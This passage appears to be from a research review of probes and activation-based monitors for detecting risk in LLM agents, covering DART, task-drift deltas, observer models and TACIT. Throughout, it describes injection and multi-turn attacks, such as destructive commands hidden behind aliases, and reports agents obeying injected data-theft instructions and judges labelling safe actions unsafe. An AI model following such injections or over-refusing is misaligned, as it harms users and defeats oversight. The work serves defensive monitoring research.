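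The failed detection matters more for the question of whether the model's risk state evolves, because the danger changes partway through the task. A score that tracked risk should have risen when the injected text appeared. A probe that had only learned to recognise malicious user requests would fail this way. But the injected contexts also differ from the training data in other respects, which could confuse a probe that did track risk in familiar tasks. Training a probe on some injected trajectories and testing it on new ones would show whether the model's internal state contains risk information that a probe can read.

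*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* (2026) examines a probe for an agent that reads web pages as images. The probe distinguished clean pages from pages with a malicious banner almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. But it could distinguish clean pages from pages with a banner of scrambled, meaningless text equally well, and it could not reliably tell scrambled banners from malicious ones. For injections placed in the page's text or in tool output, four simple numbers describing each case were enough to separate attacks from clean pages. The labels recorded only whether an injection was present, so a high AUROC didn't show that the model had recognised a malicious instruction.

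### Safe actions inside harmful tasks

*RealControlBench* contains the kind of step that the earlier training set left out. Cai and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Luo's, recorded 4,729 actions by Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on command-line tasks. Each record holds the task, the earlier steps and the proposed action, but not its result. Human experts labelled every action by what it would do, regardless of the task's aim. For example, a user asks how many lines in some text files do not contain the word "error". A command that skips the lines containing "error" while counting is safe, but one that deletes them from the original files is unsafe, even though the request was harmless.

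Of the 2,755 actions from harmful tasks, 1,510 (55%) were safe, including refusals and ordinary inspection. If the tasks in Luo and colleagues' benchmark are similar, the steps missing from their training data may be common.

Cai and colleagues used the snapshots to test how well each model judged actions from its own trajectories. They asked the model to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and tried to improve its answers with a more detailed prompt or with steering. The second column, calculated from the label counts, shows the score a model would get by always answering "safe".

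| Model | Always "safe" | No help | Detailed prompt | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 37.15% | 46.88% | 48.26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 33.83% | 48.87% | 51.13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 34.67% | 51.05% | 46.10% |

Every method did worse than always answering "safe", because the models called far too many actions unsafe. Steering made the models more willing to accept actions in benign tasks, but had almost no effect on how they judged safe actions in harmful ones. With the best steering method, Qwen judged 51.28% of actions from benign tasks correctly, up from 10.26%. In harmful tasks, Qwen and Gemma called every action unsafe under every method, including the safe ones, and Llama recognised between 1 and 8% of the safe actions.

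These are the models' stated answers, and their hidden states may distinguish the two kinds of action even when the answers don't. But the pattern makes the shortcut more plausible, because models of this size judged an action by its task even when they were shown the action.

A researcher could use the snapshots to test a step-level probe directly. They could replay the context before each action, record the probe's score, and compare the scores for safe and unsafe actions from the same harmful task. The same comparison in benign tasks needs more data, since only 6 of the 1,974 actions in those tasks were unsafe.

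## Adding up internal shifts across an agent's turns

Luo and colleagues' probe read one hidden state at each step and missed malicious instructions that arrived in a tool result. Wang and colleagues instead measure how far each new piece of text moves the hidden state, and add up these movements over the task. They designed the method for attacks in which every message looks acceptable by itself and only the total might reveal the harm. Their monitor, DART, raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold and then adds a warning to the agent's context. They tested it on six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: four Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

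### Transitions, scores and the running sum

DART divides the agent's context into segments. A segment is a new user message or tool result, together with whatever the agent wrote since the previous one. Let $h_0$ be the hidden state at the end of the system prompt, and $h_{i+1}$ the hidden state at the end of segment $i$, counting from 0. The transition is the change from one to the next, and its score is the part of that change that lies along a fixed unit direction $u$:

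$$\delta_i=h_{i+1}-h_i,\qquad r_i=\delta_i\cdot u.$$

The running sum adds the scores so far:

$$A_t=\sum_{i=0}^{t} r_i.$$

DART raises an alarm the first time $A_t$ exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that about 10% of a separate set of harmless runs would cross it.

To find the direction, they start from the average transition in harmful trajectories minus the average in harmless ones:

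$$w=\bar\delta^{+}-\bar\delta^{-}.$$

This is the subtraction that gives a harm direction, applied to changes in the hidden state instead of the states themselves.

### The sum as a reading of the current state

Written out for three segments, the sum is

$$A_2=(h_1-h_0)\cdot u+(h_2-h_1)\cdot u+(h_3-h_2)\cdot u=(h_3-h_0)\cdot u.$$

The intermediate states cancel for any number of segments, so $A_t=(h_{t+1}-h_0)\cdot u$. Suppose the projections of the four states on $u$ are 2, 3, 7 and 6. The scores are then 1, 4 and −1, and their sum is 4, the last projection minus the first. A trajectory with projections of 2, −5, 0 and 6 has the same sum. The sum therefore doesn't depend on the states in between, unlike Kulkarni's path length, which adds distances that can't cancel.

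If every run has the same system prompt, $h_0\cdot u$ is a constant, so at any given segment the running sum ranks trajectories in the same order as the current hidden state's projection on $u$. A high AUROC for the sum therefore shows that the current state encodes something that differs between harmful and harmless runs. This difference may depend on the history, but adding up transitions doesn't show that it does, or that the model itself keeps a running total.

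Transition scores are still useful because they show which segment moved the state most, so an operator can trace an alarm to a particular message or tool result. Fitting a direction to changes in the state also helped on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injected tool results. When trained on three of the benchmark's four tool groups and tested on the remaining one, transition scores reached an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.884 for scores based on whole states.

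Wang and colleagues compare complete trajectories by the highest value the sum reached. Like the running maxima over a single response, this value reflects an early peak even if the hidden state later returns to normal.

### One benchmark with risk throughout and one with sparse risk

*Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 harmful tasks for agents that use files, a terminal, a database, a browser or the note-taking service Notion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each task as a conversation, with 3.19 user turns on average. In one example, the user names a destructive command "backup" and later asks the agent to run it. In another, the agent lists some directories, then deletes them one by one. Spreading the tasks over several turns raised the share that agents completed by 16 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues treat every turn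 in these conversations as part of the attack.

*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a harmless task, made up of a prepared workspace and scripted user messages, and inserts harmful material at chosen points. In one type of attack, the agent adds an innocent-looking fragment to a file at each turn, then runs the completed file. The runs that Wang and colleagues monitored had an average of 6.7 segments, of which an average of 1.8 contained injected material.

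### Benign drift

On ASEval, the uncorrected direction $w$ gave poor results because ordinary segments also moved the sum. Wang and colleagues examined this on recorded trajectories for Qwen3-8B, where a harmless segment scored −5.98 on average and the first injection came at turn 3.75 on average. If the decline is even, the sum has fallen by

$$5.98\times 3.75\approx 22$$

before the attack begins. An injection that raised the sum by 20 would still leave it below its starting point. The sum was highest at the opening segment in all 40 harmful runs, before the attack had begun in most of them.

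A peak at the opening carries no information about a later attack, because the opening belongs to the harmless task. In this analysis, the scores of individual segments distinguished injected segments from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.828, but the sum lost this signal and had an AUROC of only 0.409.

The average drift doesn't fully predict how often harmful runs peak at the opening. When Qwen3-8B ran as a live agent, harmless segments scored −12.74 on average, yet only 17% of harmful runs peaked there. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was just −0.72, and 60% of harmful runs peaked at the opening. The decline is evidently uneven, so the figure of 22 only roughly indicates what happens in a single run.

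### Removing the drift from the direction

The first correction makes the average harmless transition score zero. It removes from $w$ the component along that average:

$$u_1=w-(w\cdot\hat b)\,\hat b,\qquad \hat b=\frac{\bar\delta^{-}}{\lVert\bar\delta^{-}\rVert}.$$

Individual harmless segments still differ from their average. If user messages score 3 and tool results score −3, the average is zero, but several user messages in a row will raise the sum. The second correction therefore finds the directions $v_1, v_2,\dots$ along which harmless transitions vary most. These are the leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix

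$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\delta_i-\bar\delta^{-})(\delta_i-\bar\delta^{-})^{\top},$$

where $n$ is the number of harmless transitions. The correction removes the components along these directions in the same way.

An invented example with a three-number state shows both steps. Harmless user messages change the state by $(2,3,0)$ and harmless tool results by $(2,-3,0)$, so with equal numbers of each the average change is $(2,0,0)$. A tool result with an injected instruction changes the state by $(1,1,3)$. Subtracting the average from this gives the uncorrected direction, $(-1,1,3)$. The table compares an attack (one user message, three harmless tool results and one injected tool result) with a harmless conversation of three user messages. For simplicity, the directions are not rescaled to length 1.

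| Direction | Running sum, attack | Peak | Running sum, harmless | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, (−1, 1, 3) | 1, −4, −9, −14, −5 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Average removed, (0, 1, 3) | 3, 0, −3, −6, 4 | 4 | 3, 6, 9 | 9 |
| Main variation also removed, (0, 0, 3) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 9 | 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Removing the average moves the attack's peak score from the opening to the injection, but the harmless conversation still scores higher. Only the last direction correctly scores the attack above the harmless conversation.

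Qwen3-8B behaved similarly on ASEval. The table shows the results as Wang and colleagues removed more directions, counting the harmless average as one of them.

| Directions removed | AUROC | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.712 | 33% | 0% |
| 1 (average only) | 0.750 | 45% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.912 | 72% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.929 | 75% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.966 | 65% | 0% |
| 16 | 0.958 | 78% | 0% |

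These figures come from the test runs, but the team had already chosen 16 directions for ASEval using other data. Removing them lowered the AUROC of individual segment scores only slightly, from 0.697 to 0.685. The correction reduces the ordinary variation that hides an injection in the sum, but it doesn't make the injection easier to recognise when it arrives.

Position in the trajectory accounted for 57% of the variation along the harmless average in Qwen3-8B and 65% in Qwen3-32B. The next two directions mostly separated tool results from user messages, and later ones partly separated one tool from another. Segment length explained at most 21% of the variation along any direction. Removing this information could discard evidence of risk in other tasks. If most dangerous actions go through the terminal, for example, the directions that distinguish the terminal from other tools may also contain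 some of that evidence.

With the corrected direction, Qwen3-8B's live runs still drifted by an average of 0.91 per harmless segment, but now upwards. This is small over seven segments, but if the drift continued at that rate, it alone could bring a harmless task of fifty segments to the threshold. The drift would probably slow down, because the hidden state can't move in one direction forever, but only harmless runs of that length could show whether it slows before reaching the threshold.

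### Detection and false alarms

The improvement on ASEval appeared in all six models. Each cell gives the result for the uncorrected direction, then the corrected one, on 40 harmful and 40 harmless runs per model.

| Model | ASEval, AUROC | ASEval, attacks flagged | MT-AgentRisk, harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.712 → 0.958 | 33% → 78% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.603 → 0.979 | 7% → 75% | 15% → 5% |
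| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.573 → 0.946 | 12% → 85% | 35% → 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.651 → 0.942 | 10% → 78% | 30% → 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.644 → 0.897 | 25% → 75% | 12% → 5% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.710 → 0.943 | 40% → 60% | 28% → 28% |

On ASEval, the corrected monitor flagged none of the harmless runs. On MT-AgentRisk, both directions flagged every attack, with AUROCs of at least 0.991, so the correction could improve results only by reducing false alarms.

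The threshold should have produced about four false alarms in every 40 harmless runs. It produced none for any model on ASEval and eleven for Mistral on MT-AgentRisk. The runs used to set the threshold can't have been fully representative of the test runs, so an operator who needs a particular false alarm rate could not rely on this calibration.

The correction also made the sum peak later. With the uncorrected direction, the sum peaked before the first injection in 45% of Qwen3-8B's live attacks and in all of Qwen3-32B's. With the corrected direction, it peaked at or after the injection in 95% of Qwen3-8B's attacks. The largest single score fell on an injected segment 78 to 83% of the time in five of the six models, compared with 22 to 30% by chance, but for Qwen3-8B this figure stayed at 67.5%.

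Some alarms still came before the first injection. Wang and colleagues report that 84 to 87% of flagged runs crossed the threshold at or after that point. A model that flags 78% of attacks therefore flags only about two thirds of them once the attack has begun.

The early alarms are also puzzling, because an ASEval attack should match its harmless source up to the first injection. Any alarm before that point should also have sounded in the harmless run, but no harmless run raised one. Either the sources of those attacks were not in the test set, or the attacks already differed from their sources before the marked injection. Such a difference could help the monitor even if it were unrelated to risk.

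### After the injection

Under the combination hypothesis, the score should stay high after an injection only while the agent is on course to follow it. With the corrected direction, the ASEval peaks fall mostly on the injected segment, so the score doesn't usually keep rising as the agent gets closer to the harmful action. If the score drops as soon as the next harmless tool result arrives, that fits the current-content hypothesis. If it stays just below the peak, the hidden state retains something from the injection. Wang and colleagues report where the peaks fall but not what happens afterwards, although their stored readings for each segment could show this for at least one model.

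MT-AgentRisk could provide another test. Li and colleagues lengthened some of its attacks by inserting simple, unrelated tasks between the original turns, which led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete more of the harmful tasks. Reading a model's hidden states during the unrelated tasks would show whether the risk score persists.

### What near-perfect separation on MT-AgentRisk could mean

The monitor caught every attack in MT-AgentRisk, where the harm is spread over several turns. However, many of the alarms came when only one segment had arrived, so those detections didn't depend on accumulation. Wang and colleagues also compared warnings that quoted the highest-scoring segment with warnings that quoted the two highest. The quoted text was the same in 158 of 160 attacks, which they attribute to the attacks being short and to the many alarms raised after a single segment.

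An alarm can occur after the first message because that message already contains the harmful command. About 70% of the rewritten tasks keep the original harmful task intact and hide it behind a layer such as an alias or a file. If the first message defines "backup" as a command to delete files, for example, a single-turn harm direction might detect it too.

The first message of an attack may also differ from a harmless one in topic or wording. Wang and colleagues matched each attack to a harmless conversation by the tools it used, not by subject. Claude wrote all the attack conversations, and it may have used phrases that rarely appear in the harmless ones. The direction was fit in a space of several thousand dimensions using 30 harmful and 30 harmless trajectories, so a consistent difference in style could be enough to separate the two groups.

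They did match the topics in a secondary test without tools. The attacks hid a harmful goal behind questions about a related person, organisation or event, and the harmless conversations covered the same subject. The uncorrected direction flagged 92 to 100% of successful attacks on five models and wrongly flagged 7 to 15% of harmless conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it flagged only 14% of successful attacks. Topic can't explain the good results on the five models, but the harmful and harmless questions came from different collections and might differ in style.

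A closer control for agents would compare two conversations that differ only in one definition. In the attack, the user defines "backup" as a command that deletes a folder. In the harmless version, the command copies the folder. Several identical messages follow, and then the user asks the agent to run "backup". Because the topic, tools, number of turns and last message are the same, only the earlier definition can account for a difference in the final reading. In a third version, the user replaces the harmful definition with the copying one before the final request. The final reading should then fall to the harmless level if it reflects the current risk, but stay high if it only reflects the earlier alarming text.

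For attacks split into individually harmless pieces, the twin should leave out or replace the piece that completes the harm. The test should measure how soon the reading separates the attack from its twin once their contexts differ, and whether it does so along a direction fitted to other tasks.

### Detecting a new task in retrieved text

An earlier study used such controls for a narrower question. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked for "task drift", which occurs when a model starts to follow instructions in a retrieved document instead of keeping to the user's task. They took the hidden state after the user's request and again after the document, and subtracted one from the other:

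$$\Delta=h_{\text{request + document}}-h_{\text{request}}.$$

They call this an activation delta, and it is the precursor of the transition in DART. The method compares activations once per document and keeps no running sum. To make the difference clearer, they added a prompt at both points asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, though they found this may not be necessary.

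A linear classifier on these deltas reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models. Its training data contained ordinary injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and its test data contained jailbreaks and malicious instructions, neither of which appeared in training.

In the strictest test, the clean and poisoned documents were about the same topic and contained the same questions. The poisoned version told the model to answer a question, while the clean version included the question and its answer as part of the prose. On Phi-3 3.8B, the two early layers tested gave AUROCs of 0.577 and 0.618, while the later layers gave 0.989 to 0.997. The later layers represent whether the text gives the model an instruction. Topic and vocabulary can't explain their higher AUROCs.

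That is still different from representing danger, which Abdelnabi and colleagues didn't try to measure, because they count any instruction in a document as a security violation. They also found that a distance computed from the hidden states was about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected task. The distance is therefore useful for detecting an instruction, but it poorly predicts whether the model will follow it.

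Wang and colleagues found something similar for injected instructions. When they put a harmless goal inside the wrapper of an injection attack, the direction in Qwen3-8B flagged 98% of cases, compared with 100% of malicious ones and none of the long harmless texts without instructions. The average score was 8.6 for harmless instructions and 21.5 for malicious ones, so harmfulness also had some effect. When the wrapper stayed the same and only the goal varied, hidden states could separate malicious from harmless goals with an average AUROC of 0.97 across a range of layers, and 0.89 when the harmless goals also required actions with outside effects. The hidden states therefore contain more information about harm than the monitor's threshold uses.

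Activation deltas show at best a modest advantage over text monitors. On their own test set, Abdelnabi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.996 for their activation-delta classifier, 0.988 for Microsoft's Prompt Shields and 0.974 for Prompt Guard, an open text classifier. On a harder private set, their classifier reached 0.934 and a proprietary text classifier reached 0.959, but theirs rose to 0.989 after retraining on similar data. All of these figures measure how well the classifiers detect injected instructions, not how well they predict later actions.

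### When the agent itself makes the unsafe choice

Readings of this type are much weaker when no harmful instruction comes from outside. Wang and colleagues tested them on Agent-SafetyBench, where the agent itself decides to act unsafely, for example by sharing a confidential file externally. Even with new directions fitted to these cases, AUROC on held-out data was only 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models and close to chance for the weakest. A more complex classifier that combined several layers did no better.

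They suggest that an injection is an external event that visibly reorganises the hidden state, whereas a bad decision looks much like an ordinary one. The failure may partly reflect a lack of data, since there were only about 30 unsafe cases per model. But an internal risk state should also reflect danger from the agent's own choices, and the method gives the least evidence of such a state in these cases.

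### Refusal as the measure of success

When DART raises an alarm, it adds a reminder that quotes the segment with the highest score. For harmful conversations, the reminder ends with an instruction not to carry out "that step or the wider task" and to say that the agent can't help. The attack success rate fell from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval.

An attack counts as successful here if the agent's final response is not a refusal. This can differ from whether the agent did harm. If an agent runs a destructive command and then refuses to continue in its last message, the attack counts as failed. The attack counts as successful if the agent ignores an injected instruction and finishes the user's harmless task, even though that is the best possible outcome on ASEval.

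The original benchmarks used stricter measures. Li and colleagues had a language model judge whether the agent completed the harmful task. Ma and colleagues had a language model inspect the whole record, including tool calls, and it found that agents carried out the targeted harm in 47.4% of attacks that used the team's own techniques. They tested other models, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 97%, but it shows how much a change of measure could matter. Without DART, agents also did not refuse in 97% of the harmless ASEval runs. The attacks hardly changed how often agents refused, so refusal rates are a poor measure of how often they obeyed the injections.

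The measure may also favour DART over ToolShield, the defence that Li and colleagues released with MT-AgentRisk. ToolShield lets an agent try its tools in a sandbox beforehand and adds the lessons to its context as general guidance. It reduced non-refusal on MT-AgentRisk from 84% to 55%, compared with 25% for DART. But DART's reminder explicitly asks the agent to refuse, and Wang and colleagues count refusals. It would be fairer to compare how often agents complete harmful actions under each defence.

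Refusals of harmless requests did not change on ASEval, where there were no false alarms, but rose from 7% to 15% on MT-AgentRisk. In 15 runs with an injected instruction to steal data, the reminder, which quoted the suspicious text, raised Qwen3-8B's rate of obeying the instruction from 33% to 87%. The team suggests that a small model may read the quotation as a new instruction. Replacing the suspicious tool result with a notice that the system had withheld it reduced the rate to zero.

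### Moving the state back

The reminder acts through text, so its effect doesn't show whether the agent uses the measured direction to choose its actions. Wang and colleagues tested this separately on injected tool results, using 37 cases where Qwen3-14B had carried out the attacker's instruction. They changed the hidden state $z$ at one layer while the model wrote its next action:

$$z'=z-\alpha\,(z\cdot u-\mu)\,u,$$

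where $\mu$ is the average projection for clean contexts. At $\alpha=1$, the projection becomes exactly $\mu$. At $\alpha=2$, it goes past $\mu$ by the original distance.

A case counted as corrected only if the attacker's action disappeared and the model still worked on the user's task. This is a better measure than refusal because a model that stops doing anything doesn't pass. At strengths up to 1, steering corrected at most 16% of cases at any layer. At a strength of 2, it corrected 68% when applied halfway through the model, but almost none near the final layers, even though the projections of clean and injected contexts were farthest apart there.

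Restoring the state's normal value was not enough to restore normal behaviour, much as patching in the chat value left most unsafe calls in place. Pushing the state well beyond its normal value did change the action. The model still carried out the user's task, which makes a general breakdown a less likely explanation. The team used random directions as a control for a different intervention, which added learned vectors to the end of the context. On the two larger models they tested, random directions worked at least as well as the measured one in that intervention. They report no such control for steering at a strength of 2. A random push of equal size would show how much of the 68% depends on the direction.

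## Reading risk with a model that is not the agent

DART and the step-level probe for command-line agents both take readings from the model that acts. Other monitors take them from an observer model, which reads a trajectory it did not produce. Anyone who runs an agent on a closed model such as GPT-4o has little choice but to use an observer, because outsiders can't see the closed model's activations.

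Observers also provide a control for claims about an agent's internal state, because an observer's hidden states depend only on the transcript it reads. If a probe detects risk as well from those states as from the agent's own, the information is in the transcript, and the probe's success on the agent shows only that the agent processed its context. The agent may still have a risk state that affects its actions, but the probe is not evidence of one.

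### Comparing an agent with an observer

Comparing one agent with one observer is not enough, because one of the two models may simply be the better reader. A fairer test uses two agents, X and Y. Each model reads its own trajectories and the other's, and the researcher trains a separate probe for each of the four combinations. If $A_{XY}$ is the AUROC when X reads Y's trajectories, the advantage of reading one's own is

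$$\Delta=(A_{XX}-A_{YX})+(A_{YY}-A_{XY}).$$

The AUROCs below are invented.

| Result | X reads X | Y reads X | X reads Y | Y reads Y | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is the better reader | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Each model reads itself better | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

In both rows, X's hidden states predict X's behaviour better than Y's do. Only the second row suggests that a model's hidden states contain something about its own behaviour that the other model can't recover from the text.

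Researchers have run similar comparisons to test whether a model can describe itself better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour, and trained each on claims about the other. The model trained on another's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that could identify its own sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is. A different model given the same prompt and text could identify it equally well. Other experiments found that models have an advantage in describing themselves, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed.

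These experiments test what models report, and hidden states may contain more. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model can have an advantage with its own activations simply because it already computes in that activation space, whereas another model must first learn to translate from it. The test with X and Y avoids this problem because each model reads the text itself and gets its own probe.

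### A danger in the tool's description

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) uses observers to study two kinds of danger. The first is harmful content, such as instructions for turning a drone into a weapon, which appears directly in a request, reply or action. The second is unsafe tool use, which depends on how an action fits the rest of the trajectory. Suppose a user asks an agent to check an invoice and the agent pays it. Even if the payment goes to the right vendor for the right amount and no message looks harmful, the action is unsafe because the user authorised only a review.

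To isolate unsafe tool use, Jiao and Anderson took 180 pairs of trajectories from TraceSafe, a benchmark that edits benign trajectories to make them unsafe. The trajectories in each pair have the same messages and final action, and differ only in the schema of the tool that the agent calls, which is the text that lists and explains the tool's arguments. In one pair, an agent logs in to Twitter with the user's credentials. The benign schema names the arguments "username" and "password" and describes both. The unsafe schema names them "u" and "p" with no description, so it doesn't show which one should receive the password.

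They gave these pairs to three guard models, separate models that label text safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard and LlamaGuard3 are for moderating chat, and AgentDoG is for agent trajectories. A guard's output score is its logit (score before conversion to a probability) for "unsafe" minus its logit for "safe". Rank accuracy is the share of pairs in which the unsafe trajectory gets the higher score, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

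Rank accuracy is less demanding than AUROC because it compares each trajectory only with its partner. Suppose one pair scores 5 (unsafe) and 4 (safe), and another scores 2 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). Rank accuracy is 1, but AUROC is 0.75 because the unsafe trajectory with a score of 2 falls below the safe one with a score of 4. A monitor with a single threshold would misclassify at least one of the four trajectories.

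The guards' outputs were at chance or below on the tool-use pairs. Jiao and Anderson then computed a difference-of-means direction between the unsafe and safe trajectories at each layer, using the last token. On held-out pairs, its rank accuracy reached 0.94 in the guards and 0.98 in the general-purpose models the guards were made from.

The direction has an advantage over the guards' outputs, because it comes from labelled examples of exactly this difference. But the hidden states must contain the information for it to work at all. A cruder explanation is that the direction detects a vague schema anywhere in the context. To check this, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never calls, matched for schema length and position in the list of tools. In Qwen3-4B, the results at the best layer were:

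| Comparison | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|
| Called tool edited, against no edit | 0.981 |
| Unused tool edited, against no edit | 0.544 |
| Called tool edited, against unused tool edited | 0.956 |

The hidden states therefore reflect the connection between the edited schema and the action. This is good evidence that a model combines distant parts of a trajectory, as the combination hypothesis requires. However, the model was reading a completed trajectory that already included the action.

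It is less clear that the direction represents danger. Jiao and Anderson did not rerun the trajectories after editing the schemas, so "unsafe" refers to the hazard TraceSafe assigns, not to anything that went wrong. The same Twitter login might work with either schema. The direction could instead represent "the agent called a poorly documented tool", which could also describe a call to a harmless tool, such as one that converts miles to kilometres. Editing the schemas of harmless tools that the agent does call would distinguish danger from poor documentation.

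### Different directions for content and tool use

For harmful content, Jiao and Anderson used 258 pairs of trajectories from HAICOSYSTEM, a set of simulated conversations between agents and users. The trajectories in each pair share a scenario and tools but differ in what the agent says. In one pair, a user asks how to modify a drone for aggressive use, and the agent refuses in one trajectory and explains how in the other. The guards' outputs had a rank accuracy above 0.7. The best internal reading in Qwen3-4B reached 0.733, well below its result for tool use, perhaps because the texts in these pairs differ in many ways besides harmfulness.

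The directions for the two kinds of danger were nearly orthogonal through most layers of both general-purpose models. A split-half check rules out noise, which could also produce this result because two random directions in Qwen3-4B's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{2560}\approx 0.02$. Directions estimated from separate halves of the data for the same kind of danger had a similarity of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama.

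They also tested each direction on pairs with the other kind of danger, and rank accuracy fell in all three guards. The two kinds of pairs came from different benchmarks, so the researchers repeated the test within *ATBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 agent trajectories with one safety label each. They first removed the direction that separates all unsafe trajectories from benign ones, then trained a readout for each kind of danger. Each readout had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on its own kind and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

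The second pair of figures is less informative than it looks, because removing the shared direction can leave remainders that point in opposite directions. Suppose that, measured from the benign average, tool-use cases lie at $(4,1)$ and an equal number of content cases lie at $(4,-1)$. These directions are similar, with a cosine of 0.88. Their average is $(4,0)$, and removing that direction leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which are exact opposites. If Jiao and Anderson estimated the shared direction as a difference of means, as in their main test, we should expect transfer below 0.5 however much the two kinds have in common. The AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 do show that each kind also has its own features.

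This is a reason to expect that a harm direction from single-turn prompts will miss some of the risk in agents. If tool misuse moves a hidden state by 10 units along one direction, and the harm direction has a cosine of 0.02 with it, the harm reading changes by only 0.2. Chat harm directions still detect many harmful requests when the model has tools, but the harmful aim is explicit in those requests, while the invoice example has no harmful aim to detect.

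The argument is indirect, because Jiao and Anderson's content direction comes from contrasting what agents said, whereas a single-turn harm direction usually comes from contrasting requests. Their tool-use direction is also narrow. They also classify prompt injection, unauthorised actions and leaks of private data as unsafe tool use, but the 180 pairs contain only vague schemas. The test therefore doesn't show whether an unauthorised payment would move the hidden state the same way as an undocumented argument.

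### Harmless words and dangerous objects

Household robots present a similar problem. *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instructions with alarming words, such as "ignite the curtain", from ones that are dangerous only because of physics, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. The team, which is not the one behind DART, used 300 safe tasks, 113 tasks with dangerous wording and 187 tasks with a physical danger.

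On Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, probes trained on safe tasks and tasks with dangerous wording caught 87 to 91% of new tasks with dangerous wording but only 20 to 33% of the physical dangers. Probes trained on physical dangers carried over better, catching 68 to 85% of the tasks with dangerous wording. PRISM, a probe trained on both kinds of danger, caught 79 to 82% of the physical dangers.

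Part of this improvement may come from a more sensitive threshold. The probes trained on one kind flagged no safe tasks, while PRISM flagged 12 to 14% of them. Comparing the probes at equal false alarm rates would remove this effect and show how much the text-based direction misses.

The two directions were also far from orthogonal, with an angle of 72 to 76 degrees between the probes' weights. Much of this separation comes from fitting probes to small samples. When the team split the dangerous tasks at random in the 3-billion-parameter model, the angle between the resulting probes was about 60 degrees. The actual angle was 16 degrees larger, well outside the range of the random splits. However, the team sorted the tasks with a list of 25 keywords, so the text-based direction may partly represent those words. A classifier that only counted words caught 70.1% of the physical dangers.

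A second dataset removes most of these clues. It pairs household objects with places to put them, and an instruction is dangerous only when a property of the object interacts with a property of the place. Every object and every place appears in both safe and dangerous instructions. A word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.497 on the 10,000 instructions, while a probe on Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.718 on object-place combinations absent from its training data. The same procedure with labels unrelated to physics gave an AUROC of 0.398.

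That last figure falls below 0.5 because of the balancing. If a fork appears in two safe and two dangerous combinations and one dangerous combination is held out, the fork appears mostly in safe combinations in the training data, so a probe that relies on which objects are present will tend to be wrong on the held-out one. The 0.718 is slightly optimistic because Wang and colleagues chose the layer using a test in which the same combinations appeared in training and testing. Still, the hidden states contain some information about how objects interact that isn't available from the words alone. PRISM reads a single instruction before any action, so the study doesn't show how such a reading would change during a task.

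### Familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

Jiao and Anderson turned their findings into a monitor called TACIT, which reads completed trajectories with an unmodified Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B. Its simplest version is one linear probe, trained on data from six benchmarks. They measured it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes:

$$\text{macro-F1}=\tfrac12\big(F_1^{\text{safe}}+F_1^{\text{unsafe}}\big),\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

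For each class, $TP$ is the number of cases correctly placed in it, $FP$ is the number wrongly placed in it, and $FN$ is the number that belong in it but were placed elsewhere. On a balanced test set, labelling every case safe scores about 33 out of 100, and random guessing scores about 50.

The table shows the Qwen3-4B probe's results with and without training data from the tested benchmark. The scores for AgentDoG, the strongest of the guards, come from the same trajectories as the second column.

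| Benchmark | Probe, benchmark in training | Probe, benchmark held out | AgentDoG-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 | 91.7 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Mean | 80.7 | 62.6 | 61.1 |

The probe's large lead over AgentDoG nearly disappears on unfamiliar benchmarks, where its score drops from 80.7 to 62.6. Each benchmark has its own format, way of producing unsafe trajectories and standard of safety, and a probe can learn all three. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the drop, because the held-out probes trained on about 7,900 trajectories, more than the probes in the first column. On TraceSafe, the source of the tool-use pairs, the held-out probe did worse than random guessing. A readout that combines several layers raised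 the held-out mean to 65.7 but scored only 48.3 on TraceSafe.

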